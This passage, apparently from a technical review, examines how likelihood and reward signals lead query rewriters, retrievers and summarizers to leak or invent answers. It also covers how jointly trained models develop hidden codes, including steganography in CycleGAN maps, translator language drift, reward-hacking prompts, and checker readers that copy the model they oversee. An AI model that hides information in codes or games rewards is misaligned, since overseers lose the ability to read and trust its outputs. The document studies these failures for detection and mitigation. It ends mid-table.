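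The datasets rank in the same order in both sets. On TriviaQA, Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to injected answers. On Natural Questions, where the total gain was largest, much of the gain came from other changes, such as putting the question into a more standard form. The rates count only correct guesses, because a query with a wrong name would not match an accepted answer, so the model may have guessed more often than the table shows.

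Jiang and colleagues describe this pattern as the model learning the best strategy for each dataset, and the SQuAD results provide some support. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not trained on this reward, injected answers fairly often on SQuAD, and their queries did worse than the original questions (49.9 and 48.1 percent, compared with 57.4). DeepRetrieval rarely injected answers there and did slightly better than the original questions, so the reward seems to have taught it when guessing helps.

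The model injected answers most often on TriviaQA, even though the original questions already worked best on that dataset and so left the least room for guesses to help. This is probably because trivia questions tend to concern well-known facts, many of which will have appeared in the pretraining data of even a 3-billion-parameter model. SQuAD includes questions such as who led the Broncos, an American football team, with 105 receptions, and a small model is much less likely to have memorized the answers.

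Injecting an answer does less harm in a search query than in a rewritten question, because the final reader still receives a real document and can check what it says. But a wrong guess can retrieve documents that mention it and may seem to support it. The benefit of a correct guess also disappears when the model searches for material it could not have seen in pretraining, such as recent news or a company's internal files. A developer who chose a query writer by its TriviaQA score would overestimate how well it searches such documents.

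## Retrievers and summarizers

A retriever is meant to find text that contains the answer, so a passage is not a leak just because it states the answer. It is a leak if it is available only because the training or test text is in the index, or if it contains the words of the answer without supporting the answer. A summarizer can also write the answer itself, whether or not the documents support it.

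### How a retriever learns from the reader

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a retriever and a reader together on sentences with missing words. The retriever turns the incomplete sentence x and each passage z into vectors, and the inner product of the two vectors is the passage's relevance score f(x, z). A softmax, which converts scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, gives the probability p(z | x) of retrieving each passage. The reader's chance of filling the gap with the correct words y is then an average over passages, called the marginal likelihood:

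p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z | x)

In practice the sum covers eight candidates, including an empty one for sentences that need no retrieval. A training step on the logarithm of this probability pushes each relevance score up or down by an amount proportional to

r(z) = [ p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1 ] × p(z | x)

Training raises a passage's score if the reader predicts the answer better with it than with the average passage. By Bayes' rule, r(z) also equals p(z | x, y) − p(z | x), the passage's probability once the answer is known minus its probability beforehand.

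Two later systems, Atlas (2022) and REPLUG, replace the marginal likelihood with a target distribution computed from the reader. In its general form, the target is a softmax of the reader's log-probabilities:

Q(z) = exp( log p(y | x, z) / τ ) / Σ exp( log p(y | x, z′) / τ )

The sum runs over all candidates z′. Training reduces the KL divergence between the retriever's distribution and Q. The temperature τ controls how strongly Q favors the best passage. At τ = 1, Q is the reader's probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

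Suppose the sentence is "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", the missing word is "pound", and the retriever currently gives three passages equal probability. The reader's probabilities below are invented.

| Passage | Reader's probability of "pound" | REALM's r(z) | Target Q at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "British shops price their goods in pounds and pence" | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| "A pound of flour makes two small loaves" | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.12 |
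| "The pound is the currency of the United Kingdom" | 0.99 | +0.25 | 0.59 |

Only the near-copy of the original sentence gains, and the passage with real evidence loses a little. Removing the near-copy changes the update to +0.21 for the evidence passage and −0.21 for the flour recipe. Keeping the near-copy and lowering τ to 0.1 gives it 99.9 percent of the target.

REALM's update is small for passages the retriever ranks low. If the near-copy started at a probability of 0.01, with the remaining probability split evenly among the other passages, its r(z) would be only +0.02. Its target under Q would still be 0.59, as long as it was among the candidates the reader scored.

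### Passages with the right words and no evidence

The flour recipe lost in this example only because the other two passages were better. If the reader's probability for the answer were only 0.05 with each of those passages, the recipe's r(z) would be +0.33, and the retriever would learn to rank it higher.

REALM's training on questions makes irrelevant matches more likely to count. The reader answers by selecting a stretch of text, and p(y | x, z) adds up its scores for every stretch that matches y, whatever the surrounding sentence is about. The reader can learn to score irrelevant matches low, but the training data do not mark them as wrong. A passage that supports the answer in different words, such as "Britain's money is called sterling", contains no match, so p(y | x, z) is zero and the passage gets the largest possible reduction, −p(z | x).

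Guu and colleagues also measure retrieval by string matching. Before any training on questions, REALM's retriever ranked a passage containing the correct answer in its top five for 38.5 percent of questions, compared with 13.9 percent for the baseline retriever. Chance matches can inflate both figures, so they probably don't explain most of the gap.

One example in the REALM paper is hard to classify. The input sentence says that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct because 3 is a "Fermat" prime, with "Fermat" missing. REALM retrieved a passage saying that 257 is a Fermat prime and that a polygon with 257 sides is therefore constructible. A model without retrieval gave "Fermat" a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, while REALM gave it 1.0 with this passage. The passage never mentions 3, so it does not prove the claim, but the same reasoning applies to 3. The reader may have used that reasoning,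 or it may have copied the word that comes before "prime" in the passage.

A passage can also raise the probability of the correct answer just by being on the right topic, which makes wrong answers more likely too. Suppose it raises the correct option's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 and a wrong option's from 0.02 to 0.20. The log-likelihood reward rises by 1.61, although the correct option's share of their combined probability falls from a third to a fifth.

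In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them passages from a fixed retriever. On five of six multiple-choice tests, retrieval raised the likelihood of the correct answer most for small models but raised accuracy most for large ones. The reversal appeared as soon as the researchers compared the correct answer's likelihood with that of the other options. A developer who selects retrieved text by the likelihood of y alone may therefore choose passages that barely improve accuracy.

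### Source text in the index

When REALM takes its training sentences from Wikipedia and also searches Wikipedia, the index contains an unmasked copy of each sentence. Guu and colleagues call retrieving the source passage a "trivial retrieval" and exclude it during pretraining. Otherwise, they argue, the source passage would get a large positive update, and if this happened often, the retriever would learn to look for exact string matches and miss other kinds of relevance.

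A retriever can exploit such a passage without receiving y as input, because the index contains y. The data-processing inequality given earlier limits an answer-blind rewriter only if z depends on x alone, so it does not apply when z also depends on that index.

Guu and colleagues did not publish a comparison with the exclusion switched off, but they trained one version on news sentences while searching Wikipedia, so the source passage was never in the index. This version scored 40.4 percent on Natural Questions, against 39.2 for the version trained on Wikipedia. The scores were 40.7 against 40.2 on WebQuestions and 42.9 against 46.8 on CuratedTrec. These mixed results give no sign that leftover copies elsewhere in Wikipedia did serious damage.

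### How much of RETRO's gain came from copying

The best measurements of what retrieved text contributes to likelihood come from RETRO, a language model that consults retrieved passages as it predicts each block of 64 tokens. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues kept the retriever frozen in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), so the results show what a likelihood signal would reward, but not what a retriever would learn from it.

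To limit leakage, Borgeaud and colleagues prevented RETRO from retrieving from the document it was predicting and removed training documents that closely resembled test documents. They also deleted the articles of one test set, Wikitext103, from their Wikipedia data. Even so, RETRO's perplexity on Wikitext103 was 3.92 when it searched the full database of 1.8 trillion tokens, compared with 18.97 when it searched only Wikipedia and 22.96 for a model without retrieval. The researchers attribute the 3.92 partly to overlapping text that their filters missed.

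To estimate how much leakage mattered overall, the RETRO researchers scored only test blocks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with the closest training text. RETRO still beat the model without retrieval on these blocks. They concluded that leakage explained a modest fraction of the gains and that RETRO could generalize from what it retrieved.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) challenged that conclusion in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* by looking at single tokens. They rebuilt a 425-million-parameter RETRO, in which retrieval lowered the average loss (the negative log-probability per token) by 11 percent overall, 42 percent on computer code and 3 percent on Wikipedia. They sorted the tokens by the length of the run of text, ending at each token, that also appeared in a retrieved passage. When the run was five tokens long, the loss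 was 6 percent of the loss for tokens with no overlap, where retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from tokens that RETRO could copy, including tokens in blocks that Borgeaud and colleagues had counted as clean.

This is strong evidence of copying but weaker evidence of leakage. If a reader learns from a genuine source that the British currency is the pound, "pound" still counts as an overlapping token, so token counts cannot distinguish copied evidence from a copied test document. The experiment also used about 2.5 percent as much data as the original, and its baseline was the same model with retrieval turned off rather than a model trained without retrieval.

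Other work confirms that likelihood rewards shared words. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) found that RETRO's gain on a block correlated considerably more with the words it shared with the retrieved text than with similarity of meaning, as measured by embeddings. *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer* (2023) trained a retriever on how much each passage raised the probability of the text that came next. The passages it retrieved shared more words with that text than those retrieved by a variant trained on word-matching scores. Passages found by an ordinary keyword search shared the most words with the query, but not with the text that followed.

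### Why removing all overlap can backfire

A retrieval system needs some overlap to train. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, trained RETRO-style models while capping the number of tokens a retrieved passage could share with the current 64-token block. With caps up to 32 tokens, the models barely learned to use retrieval. With higher caps, perplexity on new text dropped sharply, and accuracy on Natural Questions likewise improved.

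They then deliberately increased the overlap by replacing part of the retrieved text with a paraphrase of the current block. The models reached their best perplexity after about 3,000 training steps instead of 5,000. The paraphrase restates text the model has already read, and the model has to predict the next block, so the paraphrase can teach a reader to pay attention to retrieved passages without giving away the words being scored. This differs from the trivial retrieval that REALM excludes, which contains exactly those words.

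Singh and colleagues tested another kind of overlap by letting models search documents they had already seen in pretraining. For models with at least 728 million parameters, this reduced answer perplexity 72 to 92 percent as much as searching unseen documents did. A model evidently benefits from rereading a document it has not fully memorized. Overlap between the pretraining data and the index therefore does not by itself prove leakage. Leakage is a concern when the index contains the specific text or question that the developer is using to score the system.

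### Search agents that find the test answers

Agents that search the open web use an index that no developer controls and that includes published tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. A language model checked each page the agent opened for direct evidence of the answer. On the set whose cases people had labeled independently, this check found 83.3 percent of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

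The shares below are calculated from the published counts. The last two columns show how often the agent's tentative answer was correct on the turn when it found the answer and on the next turn.

| Test | Questions | Agent found an explicit answer | Correct when it found the answer | Correct on the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
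| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 149 | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

The jumps overstate the effect because a turn without a tentative answer counted as wrong, and because some agents would have reached the correct answer later without the leak.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8 percent) and its score on the 77 for which no benchmark-related web address appeared in its search results (20.8 percent). But the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, and those can account for at most 2 points of the difference. The rest may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups.

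On MedMCQA, the agent answered about 95 percent of the leaked questions correctly, and excluding them lowers its score from 87.3 to about 85 percent. Without web search, it scored 72.5 percent on the full set. Unless the leaked questions were unusually easy or hard, most of the benefit of searching came from something other than finding explicit answers.

A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99 percent with web search, but it already scored 97 percent without it, which left almost no room for inflation.

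Valyu, another commercial agent, had no leaks on the same 100 MedQA questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78 percent. These cases are leaks if the test measures whether the agent can reason to an answer, but most of them may be successes if it measures whether the agent can find the relevant study.

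None of these agents learned from a reader's likelihood during the tests. Training a retriever on that likelihood would directly reward it for ranking such pages first, since a page with both the question and its answer is the web equivalent of a trivial retrieval.

### Summaries that supply the answer

Unlike a retriever, which can only pass on existing text, a summarizer that reads the question and the documents can add information that is not in the documents. The likelihood reward does not measure whether a summary is faithful to the documents, so a summary that states the correct answer scores the same whether the documents support it, contradict it or do not mention it.

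RECOMP (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2024) is an early system of this kind. One version selects sentences from the documents and is trained to favor those that make the correct answer most likely for the reader model. Another writes new summaries and is trained to imitate a larger model's summaries, filtered to keep those that help the reader model. The filter checks how a summary affects the reader model's output, not whether the documents support the summary.

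More recent compressors often use reinforcement learning and reward correct answers instead of likelihood, but that reward is also computed without the documents. In *Less Is More*, a 1.5-billion-parameter compressor turns five documents into about two sentences for a 14-billion-parameter reader. The compressor's prompt includes an instruction to output nothing if the documents are irrelevant, but ignoring it can earn more reward. Suppose the documents don't contain the answer and the reader would get 21 percent of such questions right unaided, its average on Natural Questions. If the reader repeats whatever answer the summary gives, guessing earns more reward on average than outputting nothing whenever the compressor's guesses are right more than 21 percent of the time.

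In one published example, a compressor trained with RECOMP's method misled the reader model with an unsupported answer. The question was when the United States stopped drafting for the Vietnam War, and the correct answer is 1973. The compressor wrote that the Selective Service System "was officially abolished in December 1972", which none of the retrieved documents state, and the reader model answered "December 1972".

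The compressor trained by reinforcement learning wrote that drafting stopped in 1973 after an announcement by the Secretary of Defense, and the documents support this. It also wrote that the system was "later updated to include draft priority numbers", but according to the documents, officials were already drawing those numbers in February 1972. The reader answered "1973", so the error did not reduce the compressor's reward.

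The reader's accuracy shows that the trained summaries help, but not why. The table gives the percentage of exact matches with the correct answer.

| Test | Question only | Five full documents | Summary by DeepSeek-V3 | Summary by trained compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.4 | 38.0 | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| TriviaQA | 53.2 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| HotpotQA | 21.1 | 33.0 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
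| 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.1 | 29.6 | 28.0 | 36.7 |

In the last row, for 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the full documents added 3.5 points and compressing them added another 7.1. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, wrote less useful summaries of the same documents. Removing distracting text could explain part of the gain. The compressor may also have combined the facts itself and included the result in its summary, or it may have learned which answers are common in this dataset.

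Another experiment in *Less Is More* is consistent with dataset-specific learning. A compressor trained only on HotpotQA raised the reader's F1 score on one version of 2WikiMultihopQA by 1.8 points compared with using the full documents. The compressor trained on 2WikiMultihopQA raised F1 by 6.8 points on another version. The two versions supply different documents, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

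Apart from a few such examples, *Less Is More* evaluates its summaries only by the reader's answers. It does not report how many summaries contain unsupported statements or how much accuracy falls when those statements are removed. The search-query experiment described earlier, which deleted the injected answers and searched again, would be easy to repeat on summaries.

Two papers from late 2026 address the weakness of judging compressed text by the reader's answers. *KEEP-Bench* (2026) evaluates the compressed text directly, because a reader can answer correctly from an unfaithful summary by using its own knowledge or a shortcut in the task. *SELD* (2026) examines the loss of evidence. In its example, compression deletes the only sentence that answers a question about left and right. One reader still answers correctly because it defaults to "right", while another defaults to "left". The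 answer's likelihood is a poor warning sign of this loss. In *SELD*'s tests, it changed less when such evidence disappeared than when an equally long, harmless sentence did.

*When Less is More* (2026) studied compressors that store text as vectors instead of words and found that larger ones could preserve the source less accurately. It links the errors to "knowledge overwriting", in which the compressor's prior knowledge replaces what the text states. The finding may not extend to written summaries, but a likelihood reward would not discourage overwriting when the compressor's knowledge happens to match y.

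The choice of training data can reduce a compressor's incentive to invent answers. *EffComp* (2026), which trains a compressor to keep or drop sentences, excludes questions the reader model can answer without any documents and questions the reader model gets wrong even with all the retrieved sentences. The stated purpose is efficiency. For a compressor that writes its own text, the same filter would also remove many of the cases where only an unsupported answer could earn the reward.

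The origin of the reference answer also matters. For the prompt compressor Cmprsr, the reference answer is itself a summary of the full text, so the compressor gains little by adding a fact that the text lacks. By contrast, *ACoRN* (Kim, 2025) fine-tunes a compressor on summaries centered on information that supports the correct answer, and treats the survival of the answer string as a sign of direct evidence. That is reasonable if the string comes from a supporting sentence, which can't be determined from the string alone.

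*RECON* (2025) uses no reward for the compressor. It first trains the compressor to write clear, factual summaries, then freezes it while a search agent learns to use them. Average exact-match scores rose by 14.5 percent for a 3-billion-parameter agent and 3.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter agent, compared with the same agents reading uncompressed search results. A summarizer can therefore improve a reader's accuracy without being rewarded for the reader's answers.

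## Private codes between the rewriter and the reader

In most of the leaks described so far, anyone who read the rewriter's text could have found the answer. A rewriter can also pass the answer in a private code, which the text's ordinary meaning doesn't reveal. The clearest examples come from selectors, which only choose which parts of an input the reader receives.

### Codes made of selected words

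Developers usually train selectors to explain predictions. For example, a selector picks a few words from a review, and the reader predicts from those words alone whether the review is positive. The selected words then serve as the explanation. Training adjusts both models together to raise the probability that the reader assigns to the correct label.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a toy case of a private code. The selector works out the label from the full text, then shows the reader only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. The reader can predict every label from the word's position. The explanation is as short as possible, but it may be a word like "the", which doesn't explain the label.

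The same paper reports a real case with reviews of how a beer looks. An older selector could show at most a fifth of the words, in no more than three pieces. From a positive review that mentioned "a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only the words about the beer's dark color. The reader's accuracy was 76.4 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for a model that read the full text. The researchers conclude that the selector had split the color words into two groups, one to signal a positive label and the other a negative label. Most of these reviews begin with the color, so such a signal was nearly always available.

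The researchers inferred this code from the selected words, but color could also be weak but genuine evidence of how good a beer looks. The word limit may explain part of the lost accuracy, though probably not all of it, because the researchers' own method, which adds a model that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, reached 80.4 percent.

Their other experiments, in which the selector also receives a label predicted from the full text, give stronger evidence. When the selector could show 10 percent of each review, the label raised the reader's accuracy from 82.05 to 87.10 percent, almost the 87.59 percent possible with the full text. But the share of selected words that people had also marked as relevant fell from 86.14 to 68.37 percent. In a harder version of the task, a classifier reached 85.8 percent using only the words this selector had left out, compared with 83.1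 percent when the omitted words were chosen at random. The selector had therefore left out more of the real evidence than chance would have, while its reader scored 87.0 percent.

A code can start from a coincidence, as Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. Nearly every review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't predict the label. But if the selector happens to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, a selected full stop becomes evidence that the review is positive. Suppose 55 percent of the selected full stops come from positive reviews, and the reader learns this. Selecting a full stop then gives a reward of log 0.55, or −0.60, on a positive review and log 0.45, or −0.80, on a negative one. If the selector also happens to pick commas more often from negative reviews, training moves it toward full stops for positive reviews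 and commas for negative ones. The reader becomes more certain, which widens the difference in reward and strengthens the code.

Liu and colleagues show a positive beer review from which a selector picked only a full stop, though they call the example cherry-picked. They also trained a reader on a random 10 percent of each text, and it reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data, while a reader trained on full texts got about 58 percent from the same fragments. The second result is weaker evidence of a code, because the selector had no incentive to signal anything. The reader trained on fragments may also have memorized its training examples, since it did much worse on new reviews. The experiment does show how readily a reader learns from meaningless patterns, as it would have to for a code to work.

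### Why one feature can be enough

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that a code can be the best possible solution to a selector's training objective. Let the input x have D features, such as pixels, and let the label y have K possible values. The selector and reader together maximize the average of

log p(y | selected features) − λ × R(number of selected features)

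where R increases with the number of features and λ sets the strength of this sparsity penalty. Their Lemma 1 says that if x determines y and K is no larger than D, the best solution selects at most one feature from each input.

The proof constructs a code that assigns a different feature to each class, which is possible because there are at least as many features as classes. The selector receives all of x, so it can infer y and select the feature assigned to that class. The reader predicts y from which feature was selected, ignoring the feature's value. It can then give y a probability of 1, which makes the first term 0, its maximum. A solution that used two or more features for some class could use one instead, which would reduce the penalty without changing the predictions.

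Codes can also express uncertainty. An image of 784 pixels allows 785 selections of at most one pixel and 307,721 selections of at most two. Each selection can stand for a different set of probabilities, such as 70 percent for the digit 3 and 30 percent for the digit 8.

To demonstrate the problem, Jethani and colleagues applied an existing method, L2X, to images of handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel from each image, and its reader identified the digit with 96.0 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent for a model that saw the whole image. A single pixel contains very little information about the digit. A reader trained separately, on random sets of pixels, was only 11.4 percent accurate on the same selections, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

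The result shows that a one-pixel code works, but not that a sparsity penalty leads to one, because L2X has no such penalty. Its user fixes the number of features in advance, and the researchers chose the smallest number that kept accuracy within 5 percent of the full model's. Methods with a penalty gave less extreme results. One seemed to signal the digits 1 and 7 by selecting few pixels or none. Another, INVASE, chose much the same pixels for every digit, which the researchers attribute to poor optimization. The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not reach.

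Jethani and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. Given ten small patches selected by L2X, its own reader was right 75.0 percent of the time, but a separately trained reader was right only 54.0 percent of the time. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether their selections contained enough information for the diagnosis. L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57.

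### Hiding the feature that decides which others matter

A selector can also show real evidence and use a code for only part of the answer. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury determines which scan best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan matters, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that always shows the right scan can leave out the blood test, because the reader can infer the test result from which scan it received, but the explanation would omit a test that mattered for every patient.

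Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) extend this argument in *Hide&Seek*. They study "switch features", which affect the output only through the range their value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is warmer. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones. The reader learns that a hidden temperature means a warm day, so it predicts just as well, and the selector is penalized for one fewer feature on every warm day.

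Their theorem covers numerical outputs as well as labels, allows any number of classes, and applies even if the same features matter in every range. It implies that some solution scores better than the intended one while hiding the switch feature at least as often as that feature falls in its most common range. If there are two equally likely ranges, this solution hides an important feature at least half the time.

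Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the sign of one feature, the switch, determined which of two formulas produced the output. INVASE marked the switch as important in about 51 percent of cases and L2X in about 58 percent. REAL-X, which trains the reader separately, marked it in 100 percent, the correct figure. INVASE found 83 to 90 percent of all important features in these tests and would have found over 99 percent if it had always marked the switch.

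INVASE's result is close to the theorem's 50 percent, but the theorem only guarantees that such a solution exists, and training can find others. The two formulas used different features, so a selector could have hidden the switch feature every time and signaled the right formula through the other features it selected. INVASE nearly did this in one set of runs with slightly correlated features, where it marked the switch feature in only 5.9 percent of cases.

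A text rewriter could use omissions in the same way, even if every sentence it writes is true and useful. If it adds a reminder to check the units only when the answer is "no", a jointly trained reader can learn to answer "yes" whenever the reminder is missing.

### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

Numbers that look like ordinary measurements can also carry a code. A concept bottleneck model scores an image on concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has red wings, then predicts the species from those scores, so people can inspect the concepts to see why it chose a species. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes hard labels, which are yes or no, from soft labels, which are probabilities. Soft labels leave room for a code. If the model scores "red wings" at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another, a person reads both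 as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c stands for the hard labels, ĉ for the soft ones, and H for the remaining uncertainty about y. The leakage is the amount by which the exact scores reduce the uncertainty once the yes-or-no values are known.

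Some of this leakage happens without joint training, because a soft score is computed from the whole image and preserves some of the image's structure even if the concept stage learned nothing about species. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains the concept stage first and calls this a "zero-leakage protocol". Separate training alone does not guarantee zero leakage, though it would if the second stage received only hard labels. Joint training adds an incentive to distort the scores, which the same paper gives as the reason a jointly trained model with 16 concepts reached 65.84 percent accuracy, compared with 63.24 percent for a more constrained version.

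A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs using a score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), which measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. Scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.108. The lowest-scoring design scored low because it predicted the label directly from the image, so its concepts did not have to carry any information.

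*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that limiting the second stage to the concepts can substantially reduce its performance on the task. If the chosen concepts do not contain enough information to identify the species, a model has to leak to be accurate. Leakage may be acceptable to someone who only wants correct labels, but it makes the concepts a poor explanation of those labels.

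### A photograph hidden in a map

An image translator called CycleGAN developed a code for a similar reason. One of its networks turns aerial photographs into maps, and another turns maps back into photographs. Training rewards the pair when the second network reproduces the original photograph. But a map doesn't show details like the color of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map. Without a hidden code, the map cannot contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph.

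Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the networks hid the missing details in the map. In one case, the second network restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed only solid gray there. Increasing the contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost completely. JPEG compression destroyed it too.

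The second network helped create this code. Chu and colleagues looked for small changes to a map that would make the network produce a photograph of their choice. The changes needed became smaller as training went on, so the network had become more sensitive to faint signals. The networks learned to hide information without being programmed to, because earning the reward required more information than the maps could openly hold and both networks could adapt.

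### Translators that stop using English

The closest experiment to a text rewriter with a likelihood reward is in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), where one model translated French captions into English and a second translated the English into German. The first model's reward was the log-probability the second assigned to the correct German caption, log p(y | z) in the earlier notation. Both models had already learned ordinary translation from transcripts of talks, and the second continued training alongside the first.

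The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The first column of scores shows how much the message between the models still resembled the correct English.

| What the researchers trained | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second model (the reader) | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
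| Both models, with an added reward for fluent English | 25.05 | 27.66 |

When both models were being trained, the English became repetitive and ungrammatical, and some words changed meaning. One pair of models used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the correct English contained "child", and the second model translated it into the German word for child. "Punk" never stood for "child" in any of the training data, so the models must have developed this meaning together.

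In this private code, "punk" stood for something in the French sentence, and the second model still had to write the German itself. The first model could use the same mechanism to pass along a finished answer if it had one.

The drift contributed little to the improvement in the German. Adapting the second model alone accounted for 6.07 of the 8.21 points gained. Letting the first model change as well added only 2.14 points and lowered the English score by 14.80. Adding a reward for fluent English then improved the German further and restored most of the English, so the code was not the best way to earn the original reward. But fluency alone does not rule out codes, since the researchers found that words still changed meaning in the models trained for fluency, though less often.

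Lee and colleagues did not train the first model against a frozen second one, so their experiment cannot show how much of the drift depended on joint training.

### When language models develop codes

A frozen reader cannot learn that a full stop means "positive" or that "punk" means "child", so a rewriter trained against it can only use patterns the reader already responds to. For a language model, one of the most effective is the answer in plain words. In the worked example earlier, stating the answer came within 0.02 of the maximum reward, so even a perfect code could add almost nothing. Selectors, however, can't write the answer, so they can convey it only through a code.

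The experiments with frozen readers fit this account. The copying teacher and the prompt compressor both leaked answers in ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues trained their question rewriter only with Qwen3 readers, but it also helped Llama-3.1-8B, even when trained without a leak penalty. A code fitted to Qwen3 would probably not have worked on another company's model. However, none of these researchers was looking for codes, which are much harder to notice than open leaks.

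Freezing the reader makes codes less likely but does not rule them out, because a fixed network can respond strongly to inputs that mean nothing to people. For language models, gradient-based search can find random-looking token strings that produce a chosen behavior. A rewriter trained by reinforcement learning learns only from the texts it writes, so it is unlikely to find such strings while it still writes ordinary prose. A KL penalty helps keep its writing ordinary.

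Prompt optimization gives some direct evidence about how readable such texts are. In 2026, researchers gave models three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, and following the hint earned a higher reward. A language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a second model, whose weights stayed fixed, and kept changes that raised the reward. Most of the resulting prompts that caused frequent cheating described the exploit in plain English. Models that learned to cheat at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning.

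This is encouraging, but unlike a rewriter trained on likelihood, the model that wrote these prompts was not itself in training, so nothing pushed it away from normal English. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as the models trained with reinforcement learning, and some of what those models learned may be hard to put into words. The prompts were also not completely transparent. In a few cases, the second model still cheated to some extent after the researchers removed the sentences describing the exploit, because other parts of the prompt indirectly encouraged it.

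Jointly trained language models can also keep their messages readable. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes another network's internal state in words, and a second model reconstructs the state from the description. The first model's reward is the negative squared error of the reconstruction, which is equivalent to a log-likelihood if the errors are normally distributed with fixed variance. The setup therefore closely resembles the one in which the translators' English broke down.

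*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, the model whose internal states the pair described, could use the descriptions. In one test, it had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. Across the attributes tested, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the original text for almost every wording of the question. A model outside the pair could therefore use at least part of the information, though the result does not exclude a code in the rest of the text. The pair's training also included safeguards that the translators lacked. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude, and a KL penalty then keeps the model that writes the descriptions close to that style.

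Such safeguards may limit performance when a task is new to the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studied models that write reasoning for their own use, so each model is both rewriter and reader. On unfamiliar tasks, reinforcement learning changed the models' language more than supervised training did. The paper also proves that limiting this drift limits a model's expected reward. When copies of the same model were trained on the same task with different random seeds, they became worse at interpreting one another's reasoning.

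## When the reader is meant to check the rewriter

Sometimes the reader's job is to catch the rewriter's mistakes. A person might use a strong model's explanation to decide whether to trust its answer, or developers might give that task to a weaker model they trust more. In both cases the reader's verdict is valuable as a second opinion, but leakage leads the reader to repeat the rewriter's answer instead of checking it.

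### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a rewriter answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 percent of the time, while the reader is right 80 percent of the time on its own. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 questions both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 2. They agree on 74, and 2.7 percent of those agreed answers are wrong. If the reader instead copies the rewriter, they agree on all 100, and 10 percent of the agreed answers are wrong.

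Real readers may copy on some questions and think for themselves on others. Let a be the rewriter's accuracy, b the reader's unaided accuracy and c the share of questions on which the reader copies. Then

P(wrong | agreed) = (1 − a) × [c + (1 − c)(1 − b)] / ( c + (1 − c)[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] )

| Share of answers copied | Reader's accuracy | Questions on which the two agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Rewriter's errors caught, out of 10 |
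|---|---|---|---|---|
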